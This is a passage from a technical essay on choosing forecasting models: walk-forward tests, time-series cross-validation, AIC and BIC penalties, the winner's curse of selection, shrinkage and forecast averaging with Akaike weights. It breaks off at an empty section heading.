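More recent evidence suggests that frequent re-estimation is sometimes unnecessary. Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, tested ten models and eight averages of their forecasts on a daily and a weekly set of retail sales. The test period was a year, and the time between re-estimations ranged from one week to the whole year. For the averages of the most accurate models, forecast errors on the daily data barely changed with the time between re-estimations. For the averages of the fastest models, never re-estimating raised errors by less than 2% on the daily data and less than 3% on the weekly data. Re-estimating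 every two weeks instead of every week cut computing time by about a third on the daily data and almost half on the weekly data.

These models were trained on thousands of products at once, and Zanotti attributes the result partly to the stability of the data. An autoregression fitted to 60 months of a single series has much less information behind each coefficient. In either case, the test should follow the re-estimation schedule the forecaster intends to use. A record from monthly re-estimation is weak evidence of how a model will perform if it runs unchanged for a year.

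### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst shuffles the observations into k groups and leaves out one group at a time, rather than one observation as in the leave-one-out version. The analyst uses every observation for both estimation and scoring. But with a time series, the data used to predict March may include April. A flexible model can then interpolate between neighbouring months, which is easier than forecasting. Zou and colleagues reject random cross-validation for this reason. A case study from Stan, a statistical software project, also advises against leaving out single observations from a time series, except in a few cases.

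Autoregressions can be one of the exceptions. *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) showed that standard k-fold cross-validation can be used for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. The analyst first arranges the series as a regression table. For an AR(2) and 84 observations, the table has 82 rows, each with a value to predict and the two values before it. Five-fold cross-validation leaves out each row once, in groups of 16 or 17, so it produces 82 squared errors, compared with 24 in the walk-forward example.

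The errors must be uncorrelated, or cross-validation will underestimate the error on new data. If the model leaves out an important lag, the errors in neighbouring rows are correlated, so fitting the model to some of those rows reveals something about the row left out. *CVar {forecast}*, by Caceres and Hyndman, describes an R function that runs this kind of cross-validation and applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for correlation in the residuals. An autoregression with a few lags too many usually passes this check, but one with too few may fail.

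The result also requires a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. If the series has a predictable trend or seasonal pattern, the forecaster can remove it and cross-validate a model of the remainder. Exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks are still unsuitable because they process the series in order and cannot easily skip the missing values.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes part of this argument. For a given row, let μ be the true conditional mean, ε the noise and μ̃ the prediction from a model fitted without that row. The squared error is

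(y − μ̃)² = ε² + 2(μ − μ̃)ε + (μ − μ̃)²

The first term is the same for every model. The last term is the squared distance between the prediction and the true conditional mean, the quantity that cross-validation should compare. The ranking is therefore reliable on average only if the middle term averages zero, which requires μ̃ and ε to be uncorrelated.

With independent data, the noise in a left-out value does not affect the coefficients that produce μ̃. In an autoregression it does, because the value left out of one row is a predictor in the next. Lusompa shows that the middle term therefore does not generally average zero, even when the model is a correct AR(1) whose errors are unpredictable from the past. The resulting bias can differ between candidates, which can change their ranking, but it disappears as the sample grows.

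Lusompa does not estimate the size of the bias. For a correctly specified AR(1), a large-sample expansion suggests that it is small. The part proportional to 1/n is zero because the products of predictor and noise are uncorrelated across rows, which leaves a bias proportional to 1/n². The estimation error that cross-validation is meant to measure is proportional to 1/n, so in a long series it is much larger than the bias. If the model omits lags, the 1/n part of the bias is generally not zero, which is another reason to check the residuals before relying on cross-validation.

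Cerqueira and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models*, compared ways of estimating forecast error. Cross-validation with blocks of consecutive observations worked best for autoregressive models of stationary series, but methods that preserved time order did better on non-stationary series. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that some of the models in that study could not handle non-stationary data well, so any method of choosing among them had limited value. They recommend walk-forward evaluation unless the series is short, in which case they recommend k-fold cross-validation with checks for non-stationarity and correlated residuals.

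### Choosing the loss, the horizon and the candidates

A walk-forward test can score forecasts with whatever loss function reflects the harm a bad forecast does. Suppose a bakery loses £3 for each loaf it is short and £1 for each loaf it cannot sell. Over two days, model A forecasts 2 loaves too few and then 2 too many. Model B forecasts 3 too many and then 1 too many. A has the lower MSFE, 4 against 5, but its errors cost the bakery £8 and B's cost £4.

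Even the choice between squared and absolute errors can matter, because forecasting the mean minimizes squared error on average, while forecasting the median minimizes absolute error. If a product sells on fewer than half of all days, its median daily sales are zero, so a forecast of zero can score very well on absolute error but be useless for ordering stock. Zanotti used a squared-error measure for retail sales because many of the series had days or weeks with no sales.

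The best model can also change with the forecast horizon. In the Ontario study, ARIMA adapted quickly once it had a few observations after a turning point, but its errors grew faster than the machine-learning models' errors as the horizon increased from one week to six. A health department planning next week's staffing and one planning capacity six weeks ahead could reasonably choose different models based on the same set of forecasts.

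Walk-forward testing can also compare models whose likelihoods are not comparable, or that have no likelihood at all. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* compares ARIMA with decision trees, neural networks and the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. Each sliding window contained 1,044 business days, about four years. The models forecast the next 15 business days, and the window then moved forward by 5 days. This produced more than 2,200 test windows. AIC was still used to select the ARIMA orders.

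For the 10-year yield, the root mean squared error was 0.157 percentage points for both ARIMA and the naive forecast, which repeats yesterday's yield. It was 0.164 for TimeGPT, a pretrained forecasting model, and 0.165 for LightGBM. ARIMA and the naive forecast also did best at the other maturities. Selecting ARIMA orders by AIC therefore brought almost no improvement over the naive forecast.

Hewamalage and colleagues insist on such benchmarks and warn against judging forecasts from a graph. On a plot of one-step forecasts, the naive forecast closely follows the series because it is the same line shifted by one period. A reader notices the small horizontal gap between the two lines, but the forecast error is the vertical gap.

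### What a forecaster could have known at the time

An early argument for out-of-sample tests came from research on causality. By the economist Clive Granger's definition, advertising causes consumption if adding past advertising to the other available information improves predictions of consumption. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, argued that because such a claim is about prediction, it should be tested mainly on out-of-sample forecasts. They found no statistically significant evidence that advertising causes consumption, but some evidence that consumption may cause advertising.

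Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, brought estimation error into the comparison. With a rolling window, this error persists however long the evaluation continues, because each estimate uses a limited sample. Their tests therefore compare complete forecasting methods, including the estimation procedure and the window, instead of models with ideal parameter values. The tests also allow for models with missing dynamics or the wrong functional form.

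For example, suppose a predictor has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 0.1, and the error variance is 1. If the coefficient were known, including the predictor would lower the MSFE by 0.1² = 0.01. Estimating the coefficient from n observations adds about 1/n to the MSFE. This is 0.02 with 50 observations, so the forecaster should leave the predictor out, but only 0.005 with 200, so including it helps.

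AIC would tend to lead to the same choices here. Adding the predictor lowers −2ℓ by about 1 + 0.01n on average, which is 1.5 with 50 observations, less than the penalty of 2, and 3 with 200 observations, more than the penalty. The case for a walk-forward test is therefore stronger when the model is misspecified, because AIC's penalty may then be wrong. The test measures the effect of estimation error directly, though its results are also noisy.

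### Searching through useless predictors

Supporters also argue that trying many models produces fewer false wins out of sample than in sample. Hansen and Timmermann measured the difference in their *Comment* (2015) on Diebold's article. They simulated 50 observations of pure noise and a pool of K predictors unrelated to it. They then fitted every regression with four predictors and counted how often the best one beat the true model, which has no predictors. A win required a total squared error at least 9.49 lower, the usual 5% threshold for four extra coefficients when the error variance is 1.

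In the first sample, a single four-predictor model wins 5% of the time by construction, but the best model from a pool of 25 predictors won more than 70% of the time. On a second, independent sample, the winning rate reached 5% only when the pool had 20 predictors, or 4,845 possible four-predictor models. Overfitting helps a large model in the first sample but hurts it in the second.

AIC offers limited protection against this kind of search. Its penalty for four extra coefficients is 8, which is less than the in-sample test's threshold of 9.49 in the simulation. A forecaster who used AIC to compare all the four-predictor models with the true one would therefore choose a useless model even more often than the in-sample test did.

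But a forecaster who picks the model with the lowest MSFE does not require a margin of 9.49 either. Any improvement is enough, so useless predictors win more often than in the simulation. Hansen and Timmermann also warn that the protection weakens when analysts adjust the test to offset the estimation error of larger models. Searching for a favourable split date, a risk that Diebold also raised, can push a nominal 5% error rate above 20% in simple regressions.

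### Selecting a model, estimating its error and checking a choice

Forecasters who use walk-forward results to select a model need only know which candidate has the lowest MSFE. To estimate the model's future error, for example when setting safety stock, they need an accurate MSFE. To check a model they have already chosen, perhaps by AIC, they need to know whether it forecasts acceptably on data not used to choose it.

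Using one test period for all of these produces bias. Suppose ten models have a true MSFE of 1.25, and the forecaster tests them on the same 24 months. With independent normal errors, the standard error of each measured MSFE is 1.25 × √(2/24), or 0.36. If the measured values have a correlation of 0.9 because the models face the same shocks, the lowest of the ten will average about 1.07. The forecaster would expect an MSFE about 14% below the true one, even though each estimate was unbiased before the selection.

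The bias is smaller with fewer candidates or more forecasts. *How big problem it is that cross-validation is biased?* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, argues that people often worry too much about bias in cross-validation, since it can be negligible and a slightly biased estimator may have much less variance. Its author had also just published work on correcting the bias that selection causes.

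The simplest remedy is to keep a later period for the final test. In the 84-month example, the forecaster could select a model using forecasts of months 61 to 72 and estimate its error using months 73 to 84, but each result would then rely on only 12 forecasts. The forecaster could also treat selection as part of the method being tested. Each month from month 72 onwards, the forecaster picks the model with the lowest MSFE so far and uses it to forecast the next month. The average of these errors estimates how well the selection rule works, even if the chosen model changes along the way.

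If the forecaster computes AIC on all 84 months and then tests the selected model on months 61 to 84, those months have already influenced the choice. A fair test would select a model by AIC at each forecast origin, using only the data available then. In the example, model A had the advantage of being selected with the test months included, and it still had the higher MSFE. But a forecaster who switches to B because of those 24 errors can no longer treat B's MSFE of 1.25 as an independent estimate of its accuracy.

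Recent studies differ in how well they separate choosing a model from testing it. Zou and colleagues used 12 expanding training windows, each followed by a 12-week validation block, and did all data preparation and tuning on data from before the block. They then averaged the three models, choosing the weights that minimised the average's error over the rolling forecasts. They don't describe testing that average on a later period, so its low error is partly a result of fitting the weights. Zanotti used the same test year to rank the individual models by accuracy and to evaluate averages of the best ones. On the weekly data, the average of the best two had an error 4.9% below that of the best single model. The gain might have been smaller if the two models had been chosen in advance, although a large selection bias is less likely with thousands of series.

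The Treasury study divided its data into nine blocks and tuned each model on the first training window of each block, before the forecasts scored in that block. Its final comparison was less strict because it kept the best-scoring version of each machine-learning model from up to four combinations of window and data treatment. This gave those models an advantage over the naive forecast, which had only one version, but the naive forecast still had the lower average error at every maturity.

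## The case against relying on one selected model

Choosing the model with the lowest of several MSFEs makes it look better than it is. Choosing the lowest AIC does the same, and it can also make the forecasts worse. Lucky test errors don't change a model's coefficients, but a model can be lucky in-sample because its coefficients fit the noise, and it then uses those coefficients to forecast. Peter Hansen calls this the winner's curse of model selection, after auctions in which the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

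### Overfit lowers forecast accuracy one for one

The example behind AIC's penalty, a normal mean μ estimated by the sample average x̄, is enough to derive the result. Let η be the overfit, n(x̄ − μ)², and let η̃ be the fit on n new observations relative to the true mean. Then

η̃ = −η + 2(x̄ − μ)Σ(y_i − μ)

The penalty of 2 comes from averaging over all possible samples, but a forecaster has only one sample and one value of x̄. For that value, the last term still averages zero, so

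E(η̃ | the sample) = −η

Each unit of overfit therefore lowers the expected fit on new data by one unit. The last term has a variance of 4η, so the outcome can still differ a lot from its expected value.

In the earlier example with 25 observations and a true mean of 10, the sample average of 10.3 had an overfit of 2.25. A sample average of 10.1 would have had an overfit of 0.25. The correct deduction from the in-sample fit is 4.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, but AIC deducts 2 in both. The forecaster cannot calculate the correct deduction without knowing the true mean.

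Hansen proved that the one-for-one relationship holds in large samples for a broad class of models with any number of parameters. If the likelihood is correctly specified, the correlation between η and η̃ is −0.58. Misspecification changes the typical size of the overfit but not the one-for-one relationship. If the new sample is half as long as the old one, the expected loss is half of η.

### Genuine quality, ordinary noise and deceptive noise

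Hansen divides each model's in-sample fit into three parts:

in-sample fit = genuine quality + ordinary noise + deceptive noise

Genuine quality is how well the model would fit on average with its best possible parameter values. Ordinary noise, which Kitagawa also separated out, is the variation in fit that comes from happening to draw an easy or hard sample. Deceptive noise is the overfit η.

A model's in-sample fit measures its genuine quality plus its overfit, η, but the best model for forecasting is the one with the highest genuine quality minus η. AIC subtracts 2k from the fit, which is twice the average overfit of a model with k parameters. It subtracts the same amount from two models of the same size, so it doesn't correct for any difference in their overfit.

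For example, suppose two five-parameter models have the same ordinary noise. Model A has a genuine quality of 0 and an overfit of 9, while model B has a genuine quality of 3 and an overfit of 3. A fits the sample better, scoring 9 to B's 6, so its AIC is 3 points lower. On new data, the expected scores are −9 for A and 0 for B.

The same problem affects the choice of lag order. Hansen cites a 1978 paper by Shimizu, who noticed that AIC tends to select too many lags in the samples where the extra lags do the most harm. Those lags look useful because their coefficients overfit the sample.

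### Choosing among useless regressors

In Hansen's clearest example, the data are 100 observations of pure noise, and each of K candidate regressions has one regressor unrelated to the noise. He reversed the sign of AIC, so higher scores are better. The table shows the average scores of the models that AIC ranks first and last, and how each does on 100 new observations.

| Candidates | Best AIC score | Same model on new data | Worst AIC score | Same model on new data |
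|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.00 | −101.01 | −101.00 | −101.01 |
| 2 | −100.36 | −101.66 | −101.63 | −100.37 |
| 5 | −99.24 | −102.81 | −101.91 | −100.08 |
| 10 | −98.24 | −103.84 | −101.97 | −100.02 |
| 20 | −97.15 | −104.94 | −101.99 | −100.00 |

AIC is almost exactly right with one candidate, but with 20, the winner's AIC score is too high by 7.79 on average. The candidates are all equally good and have the same ordinary noise, so AIC ranks them only by how much they overfit. The model it ranks last has an estimated coefficient close to the correct value of zero.

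A forecaster who chose one of the 20 models at random would get an average score of −101 on new data, almost 4 points better than the model AIC selects. The difference is modest as a share of the total error, since the selected model's MSFE is about 1.05, compared with 1.01 for a random choice and 1.00 for a model with no regressor.

Adding the model with no regressor to the list would not help AIC much. With 20 independent, useless candidates, AIC would still select one of them in about 97% of samples, and BIC would in about 48%.

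A random choice does better here only because the candidates are equally good. If one of the 20 regressors instead had a true coefficient of 0.5 and a variance of 1, leaving it out would add about 25 to the total squared error over 100 observations. The best of the other 19 would reduce that error by only about 5 or 6 on average, by fitting noise. AIC would nearly always select the right regressor and score about −101 on new data. A random choice would miss it 19 times out of 20 and average about −125.

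The better model's lead would be even larger in a larger sample, so Kilian and Inoue's consistency result does not conflict with the winner's curse. The curse is worst when many candidate models are close in quality.

### What a larger search costs

An overoptimistic score for the winner is a different problem from a poor choice, but the first limits the second. Tibshirani and Rosset (2016), in *Excess Optimism*, studied criteria that estimate each model's prediction error without bias. Their main example for comparing regressions was Mallows' C_p, a close relative of AIC. They defined excess optimism as the winner's expected prediction error minus its average score, and showed that

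error of the selected model ≤ error of the best candidate + excess optimism

The lowest of several scores is, on average, no higher than the lowest of their averages, which is the best candidate's true error. The selected model's score is therefore, on average, no higher than its own true error. In Hansen's example with 20 regressors, the excess optimism is 7.8, and selection raises the actual error by 3.9.

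The excess optimism from selecting a model depends on how the candidates are related as well as on their number. Tibshirani and Rosset proved that it never exceeds 20 error variances, however long the list, if each model contains the previous one, as with autoregressions of increasing order, and none of the terms has any real effect. For a list that adds one useless regressor at a time, a direct calculation gives only about 3.3. But if the analyst can choose any subset of p unrelated regressors, the excess optimism is roughly 0.84p error variances, or about 17 with 20 regressors, a figure Tibshirani and Rosset base on Leo Breiman's work. Choosing among lag orders from 0 to 20 is therefore much safer than choosing freely among 20 separate regressors.

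Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021), in *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"*, found that part of the original analysis omitted a term. The term is zero when there is no signal, so the figures above do not change. They proved a corrected upper limit on the excess optimism for the case where there is a signal. The limit is roughly proportional to √(r ln M) when r is at least ln M, where M is the number of candidates and r is the best candidate's own error from bias and estimation, measured in units of the error variance.

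The loss from the search, relative to r, is therefore at most proportional to √(ln M / r), which is small when the best available model is large or inaccurate. This helps reconcile the winner's curse with Shibata's theorem, in which r grows with the sample and eventually becomes much larger than ln M. In Hansen's example r is only 1, so the loss from the search dominates.

Cross-validation has a similar problem. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) uses a simulation with 100 observations to compare a model containing only a constant with models that each add one predictor. At most one predictor had a real effect. The bias in the winner's score was negligible with two candidates, but with 100 candidates the score was unreliable until the real coefficient reached about 0.3. Even so, McLatchie and Vehtari judged the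 loss in actual predictive accuracy negligible at every coefficient size, so a model with a badly inflated score can still be a good choice.

### US interest rates in alternate months

Hansen tested his result on US interest rates at five maturities, from three months to ten years. He used vector autoregressions, which predict several series from past values of all of them. The models had 1 to 12 lags and allowed 0 to 5 long-run relationships among the rates, giving 72 candidates. He estimated each model on the odd-numbered months from January 1960 to May 2008 and scored it on the even-numbered months, then did the reverse. The scores are log-likelihoods, so higher is better.

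| Estimated on | Model | Lags | Long-run relationships | Score in sample | Score on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd months | Selected by AIC | 10 | 2 | 3,199 | 2,734 |
| Odd months | Selected by BIC | 2 | 0 | 2,910 | 2,889 |
| Odd months | Best on the other half | 2 | 5 | 2,953 | 2,953 |
| Even months | Selected by AIC | 10 | 4 | 3,300 | 2,720 |
| Even months | Selected by BIC | 1 | 3 | 2,981 | 2,844 |
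| Even months | Best on the other half | 2 | 5 | 3,048 | 2,874 |

AIC selected 10 lags in each half of the data, but 2 lags did best on the other half. BIC did not select the best model either, though the model it selected lost much less accuracy.

The halves are alternate months, so this was not a forecasting test. But because both halves cover the same five decades, a lasting change in the economy would affect them almost equally. Overfitting is therefore a much better explanation for the gap than instability.

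But much of AIC's failure here comes from using its large-sample penalty on models with so many parameters. The model it selected from the odd months has 246 coefficients, estimated from 291 months of data on five rates. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, recommend AICc unless the sample has more than about 40 observations for each parameter in the largest model. The usual version of AICc for systems of equations would remove nearly all of the 10-lag models' lead over the best 2-lag model.

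### One regressor chosen from 260

Hansen's other study did use separate data to choose a model and to test it. He forecast each of 131 monthly US macroeconomic series 12 months ahead. The benchmark regression used the current value of the series being forecast and the first principal component of all 131, a weighted combination that captures as much of their common movement as possible. The larger model added one regressor from a pool of 260, made up of the other 130 series and the other 130 principal components. Hansen chose the regressor that most improved the fit from 1960 to 1994, then tested both models on later data. Choosing by AIC would have given the same result, since every candidate model had the same number of parameters.

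Hansen reports the changes as differences in logarithms, which can differ considerably from ordinary percentages when the changes are large. For unemployment, his out-of-sample figure of −76.75% means that the average squared error rose from 0.26 to 0.56, or 115%. The table converts his figures for nine leading series to ordinary percentage changes in squared error.

| Series | Change in sample | Change on later data |
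|---|---|---|
| Personal income | −24% | +42% |
| Industrial production | −43% | +16% |
| Unemployment rate | −46% | +115% |
| Employment | −23% | +37% |
| Treasury bill rate | −12% | +57% |
| Treasury bond yield | −22% | −30% |
| Producer prices | −12% | +2% |
| Consumer prices | −5% | −0.3% |
| Consumption deflator | −8% | +5% |

The extra regressor made the forecasts worse for seven of the nine series and clearly better only for bond yields. Across all 131 series, larger improvements in sample tended to go with larger deteriorations out of sample.

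Overfitting may not explain all of this. The benchmark's squared error for unemployment fell from 1.02 in the sample to 0.26 afterwards, so unemployment had become much easier to forecast. The relationship between unemployment and the chosen regressor may have changed too.

A rough calculation suggests that overfitting could explain most of the increase in squared error. The largest overfit among 260 independent useless regressors averages about 9.4 error variances. Spread over 420 independent months, that would raise the squared error by only about 2%. But year-ahead forecasts made every month have overlapping errors, so the sample has closer to 35 independent observations. Spread over 35, the same overfit would raise the error by about 27% of its in-sample level, close to the observed increase of 29% (0.30 on an in-sample error of 1.02).

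Selection from a large pool could therefore explain most of the increase for unemployment, if the errors are as dependent as this calculation assumes. The increase looks large in percentage terms partly because the later period was calm. This study cannot separate overfitting from instability, so the interest-rate study is better evidence for the winner's curse.

### Comparing fewer models

The simplest remedy is to compare fewer models. In Hansen's example, cutting the candidates from 20 to 5 reduces the selected model's loss, relative to using no regressor, from 4.9 to 2.8. The forecaster should choose the candidates before looking at the results, because dropping models that fit poorly is part of the search.

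Burnham and Anderson want analysts to consider only a small number of models, chosen using knowledge of the subject. They report seeing analysts fit more than a million models to samples of 60 to 200 observations. They make an exception when prediction is the only goal, but Hansen's results suggest that forecasters should be wary of using that exception if they end the search by selecting a single model.

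If the list has to be long, McLatchie and Vehtari offer a quick check on whether the winner's lead is more than luck. They model the candidates' leads over a baseline as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_K. With K candidates, the largest lead expected from luck alone is approximately

σ_K × Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5)/K)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal distribution. The multiplier is 1.64 for 10 candidates and 2.58 for 100. If σ_K is 2, the best of 100 models needs a lead of more than about 5.2 to stand out. The check uses results the analyst already has, and McLatchie and Vehtari say that it also works with cross-validation methods that leave out future observations.

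Another level of cross-validation can give an unbiased estimate of the selected model's accuracy, but *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) points out that this does not stop the selection itself from overfitting. For this reason, the paper treats cross-validation and information criteria as tools for understanding fitted models rather than for choosing among them.

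### Shrinking the coefficients

Shrinkage reduces overfitting directly by moving estimates towards a fixed value, often zero. The forecaster can keep all the regressors with smaller coefficients instead of deciding whether to keep each one.

Tibshirani and Rosset analyse a simple version in which a regression with r coefficients multiplies all of them by the same factor. If the regression explains a sum of squares F and the error variance is σ², the factor that minimises their unbiased estimate of prediction error is

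1 − rσ²/F

or zero if this is negative. With 10 coefficients, an error variance of 1 and F equal to 25, the factor is 0.6. They show that with at least five coefficients, this method has a lower expected error than ordinary least squares, whatever the true coefficients are. The positive-part James–Stein estimator, which replaces r with r − 2, does better still. Its factor here would be 0.68.

This method searches every possible amount of shrinkage, yet its excess optimism never exceeds four times the error variance. It adjusts only one number, and small changes in the data change the coefficients only slightly, whereas they can make a search among subsets switch to a completely different model. The theorem behind this bound assumes fixed regressors and normal errors with known variance, so the bound is only a guide for autoregressions.

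Shrinkage reduces overfitting, but it also lowers what Hansen calls the model's genuine quality when the true coefficients are far from the value the estimates move towards. He simulated an investor choosing among 20 shares, using average returns and risks estimated in an earlier study. With 30 years of monthly data, the weights that looked best in the sample did worse on new data than equal weights, but with 40 years they did better. Since almost any restriction helps when overfitting is this severe, Hansen warns that a restriction's success does not show that it reflects something real about the market.

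### Combining forecasts with equal weights

A forecaster can also keep several models and average their forecasts. For any outcome, the squared error of an equal-weight average is

average squared error of the models − variance of their forecasts around the average

If two models forecast 98 and 104 and the outcome is 100, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The combined forecast of 101 has a squared error of 1, and the difference of 9 is the variance of the two forecasts around 101. Because a variance cannot be negative, the squared error of an equal-weight average is never higher than the expected squared error of choosing one of its models at random.

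In Hansen's example with 20 independent useless regressors, averaging the models divides each estimated coefficient by 20. This lowers the expected loss, relative to using no regressor, from 1 for a randomly chosen regressor to 0.05. Bagging, which averages models selected on resampled versions of the data, can also reduce the noise from selection.

Bruce Hansen (2005) also argues, in *Challenges for Econometric Model Selection*, that the best model depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. He simulated series of 200 observations from ARMA(1,1) processes and fitted autoregressions to them. For one process, 10 lags gave the most accurate estimate of a shock's effect two periods later, but no lags were best for the effect six periods later. He also notes that plausible models often produce confidence intervals that don't overlap, and that reporting only one model hides this uncertainty.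 He recommends developing model averaging as a supplement to selection.

### Akaike weights

Equal weights ignore how well each model fits. Akaike weights use AIC to give better-supported models more influence. Let Δ_i be the AIC of model i minus the lowest AIC on the list. The weight of model i is

w_i = exp(−Δ_i/2) / Σ_j exp(−Δ_j/2)

AIC is on the scale of −2 times the log-likelihood, so exp(−Δ_i/2) is a likelihood ratio adjusted for the number of parameters. The five AIC values in the table come from *AIC model selection using Akaike weights* (Wagenmakers and Farrell, 2004), but the forecasts are invented.

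| AIC | Δ | exp(−Δ/2) | Weight | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.609 | 50 |
| 204 | 2 | 0.368 | 0.224 | 54 |
| 206 | 4 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 47 |
| 206 | 4 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 52 |
| 214 | 12 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 60 |

The combined forecast is the sum of each weight times its forecast, or 50.8. The model with the lowest AIC alone would forecast 50.

The weights also show how much evidence an analyst would ignore by choosing one model. For Lake Huron, the ARMA(2,1) has the lowest AIC but only 0.31 of the total weight, compared with 0.29 for the AR(1), 0.21 for the ARMA(1,1) and 0.20 for the AR(2).

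Wagenmakers and Farrell interpret a model's Akaike weight as the probability that it is the best on the list in AIC's sense, but caution that another sample would probably give different weights. The weights also depend on the criterion. With 240 observations, replacing AIC with BIC in their example reduces the weight of the model AIC ranks first from 0.61 to 0.31 and gives 0.64 to a smaller model. Link and Barker (2006) criticise Akaike weights for favouring complex models. They suggest BIC weights with explicit prior probabilities for the models, but urge caution with those too.

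Akaike weights do not remove the winner's curse, because overfitting raises a model's weight just as it improves its AIC score. Among equally good models of the same size, the one that overfits most gets the most weight.

### When combining costs accuracy

The main objection to combining models is that it can dilute a good model with poor ones. The next table compares four methods on Hansen's example and on the version in which one of the 20 regressors has a coefficient of 0.5. The scores measure average fit on 100 new observations, and higher is better. All except Hansen's figure of −104.9 were calculated assuming independent regressors.

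| Method | All 20 regressors useless | One useful regressor |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest AIC | −104.9 | about −101 |
| Random choice | −101.0 | −125.0 |
| Equal-weight average | −100.05 | −122.6 |
| Akaike weights | about −101 | about −101 |

Equal weights do best when no predictor is useful, but they do badly when one model is clearly better, because the average keeps only a twentieth of the useful coefficient. Akaike weights do reasonably well in both cases. When the evidence is strong, they put nearly all the weight on the right model and behave much like AIC selection.

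Real candidate models usually share information, so combining them tends to reduce accuracy less than in this extreme example. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.8. If both have an MSFE of 1, their average has an MSFE of 0.9. If the second forecast's MSFE is more than about 23% above the first's, the first alone is more accurate than their equal-weight average.

Liu and Kuo (2016), in *Model Averaging in Predictive Regressions*, treat the choice of model weights as a trade-off between bias and variance. Small models leave out relevant predictors, while large ones have more estimation error. Equal weights suit candidates with similar predictive power. For other cases, they estimate the weights that minimise expected error. In their simulations, the estimated weights compared favourably with Akaike and BIC weights.

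Estimating the weights brings back some of the original problem, since the forecaster is again fitting numbers to a limited sample. Hansen notes that finding the best linear combination from data has proved difficult, and relates this to his theorem. A forecaster with two or three clearly different models and a long sample may be able to estimate useful weights, but with 20 similar models and a short sample, the error in the weights can easily exceed the gain over a simple average.

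## Which method makes better use of a short, stable series

In a short series, a walk-forward test has few forecast errors to compare. AIC uses every observation for both estimation and comparison, so holding data back should make forecasts less accurate if the process never changes. Simulations mostly confirm this, but the loss is usually small, and walk-forward selection can do better than AIC when the simplest model is nearly right.

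### The starting point sets the penalty

A walk-forward test implicitly penalizes extra parameters, by an amount that depends on where the test starts. *Accumulated prediction errors, information criteria and optimal forecasting for autoregressive time series* (Ing, 2007) derives the size of this penalty for autoregressions fitted to a process with infinitely many lags.

Let d be the share of the data before the first origin. A model with k coefficients estimated from i observations has an excess MSFE of about kσ²/i + B(k), where σ² is the error variance and B(k) is the squared bias from the missing lags. As the origin moves from dn to n, the average of 1/i is ln(1/d)/(1 − d), divided by n. The walk-forward MSFE is therefore about

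σ² + B(k) + (kσ²/n) × ln(1/d)/(1 − d)

An information criterion that charges P per parameter approximately minimises B(k) + (P − 1)kσ²/n. The two methods agree when

P = 1 + ln(1/d)/(1 − d)

| Share of data before the first origin | Equivalent penalty per parameter |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.05 |
| 75% | 2.15 |
| 50% | 2.39 |
| 25% | 2.85 |
| 10% | 3.56 |
| 1% | 5.65 |

For comparison, AIC's penalty per parameter is 2, and BIC's is 4.6 with 100 observations. If the share d is fixed, the walk-forward penalty stays constant as the series grows, like AIC's. If the test forecasts nearly every observation, d is close to 1/n and the penalty is about 1 + ln n, which grows like BIC's. Ing's proof does not cover shares that shrink this fast, but Wei (1992) had already shown in *On Predictive Least Squares Principles* that choosing the model with the smallest total squared error from the start of the series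 is equivalent to using BIC in large samples.

A late start leaves few errors to average, although it seems best under the formula because the penalty approaches 2 as the start gets later. If the test starts at the last observation, the choice of model depends on a single error.

The best starting point also depends on the process. An early start suits a true autoregression of low order, because the heavier penalty keeps out useless lags, but a later start is better when the process needs many lags. Ing compared the methods on four ARMA(1,1) processes, with 5,000 simulated series for each. The table gives his results for 180 observations. Each figure is AIC's excess MSFE divided by the other method's, so a value above 1 means the other method forecast better than AIC.

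| Autoregressive and moving average coefficients | Walk-forward, starting at 19% | Walk-forward, starting at 43% | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 1.28 | 1.07 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 and 0 | 2.21 | 1.34 | 3.59 |

In the last row, a single lag is exactly right, and BIC's heavy penalty helps. In the first row, no short autoregression approximates the process well, and AIC does best. The walk-forward test that starts at 43% is closest to AIC in every row except the second, where the two starting points tie. The differences in total MSFE are much smaller.

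### AIC as a 16% significance test

AIC's choice between two nested models amounts to a significance test at a particular level. Suppose the larger model has one extra parameter whose true value is zero. In a large sample, adding it lowers −2ℓ by approximately Z², where Z is a standard normal variable. AIC adopts the larger model if this fall exceeds 2, which happens with probability

P(|Z| > √2) = 2(1 − Φ(1.414)) = 0.157

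where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, call this level "surprisingly liberal". A conventional 5% test requires Z² to exceed 3.84. BIC's implied level is 4.8% with 50 observations, 3.2% with 100 and 0.9% with 1,000.

A liberal test makes sense for forecasting because including even a small effect can improve the forecasts more than the error in estimating it worsens them. If b is the true coefficient divided by its standard error, including the predictor improves the forecasts on average when b² is above 1. When b² is 2, a test at the 5% level would still leave the predictor out about 71% of the time, while AIC would leave it out about half the time.

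By the same calculation, a penalty of 2.39 would admit a useless parameter 12% of the time. But for a walk-forward test that starts halfway through the series, Hansen and Timmermann's limiting distribution gives a rate of about 21%. The test admits more useless parameters than AIC, despite its heavier penalty, because its comparison is noisier. Ing's equivalence is a poor guide to choosing between two small models because it holds for models with many lags, where this noise becomes negligible relative to the penalty.

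### Noise from the order of the evidence

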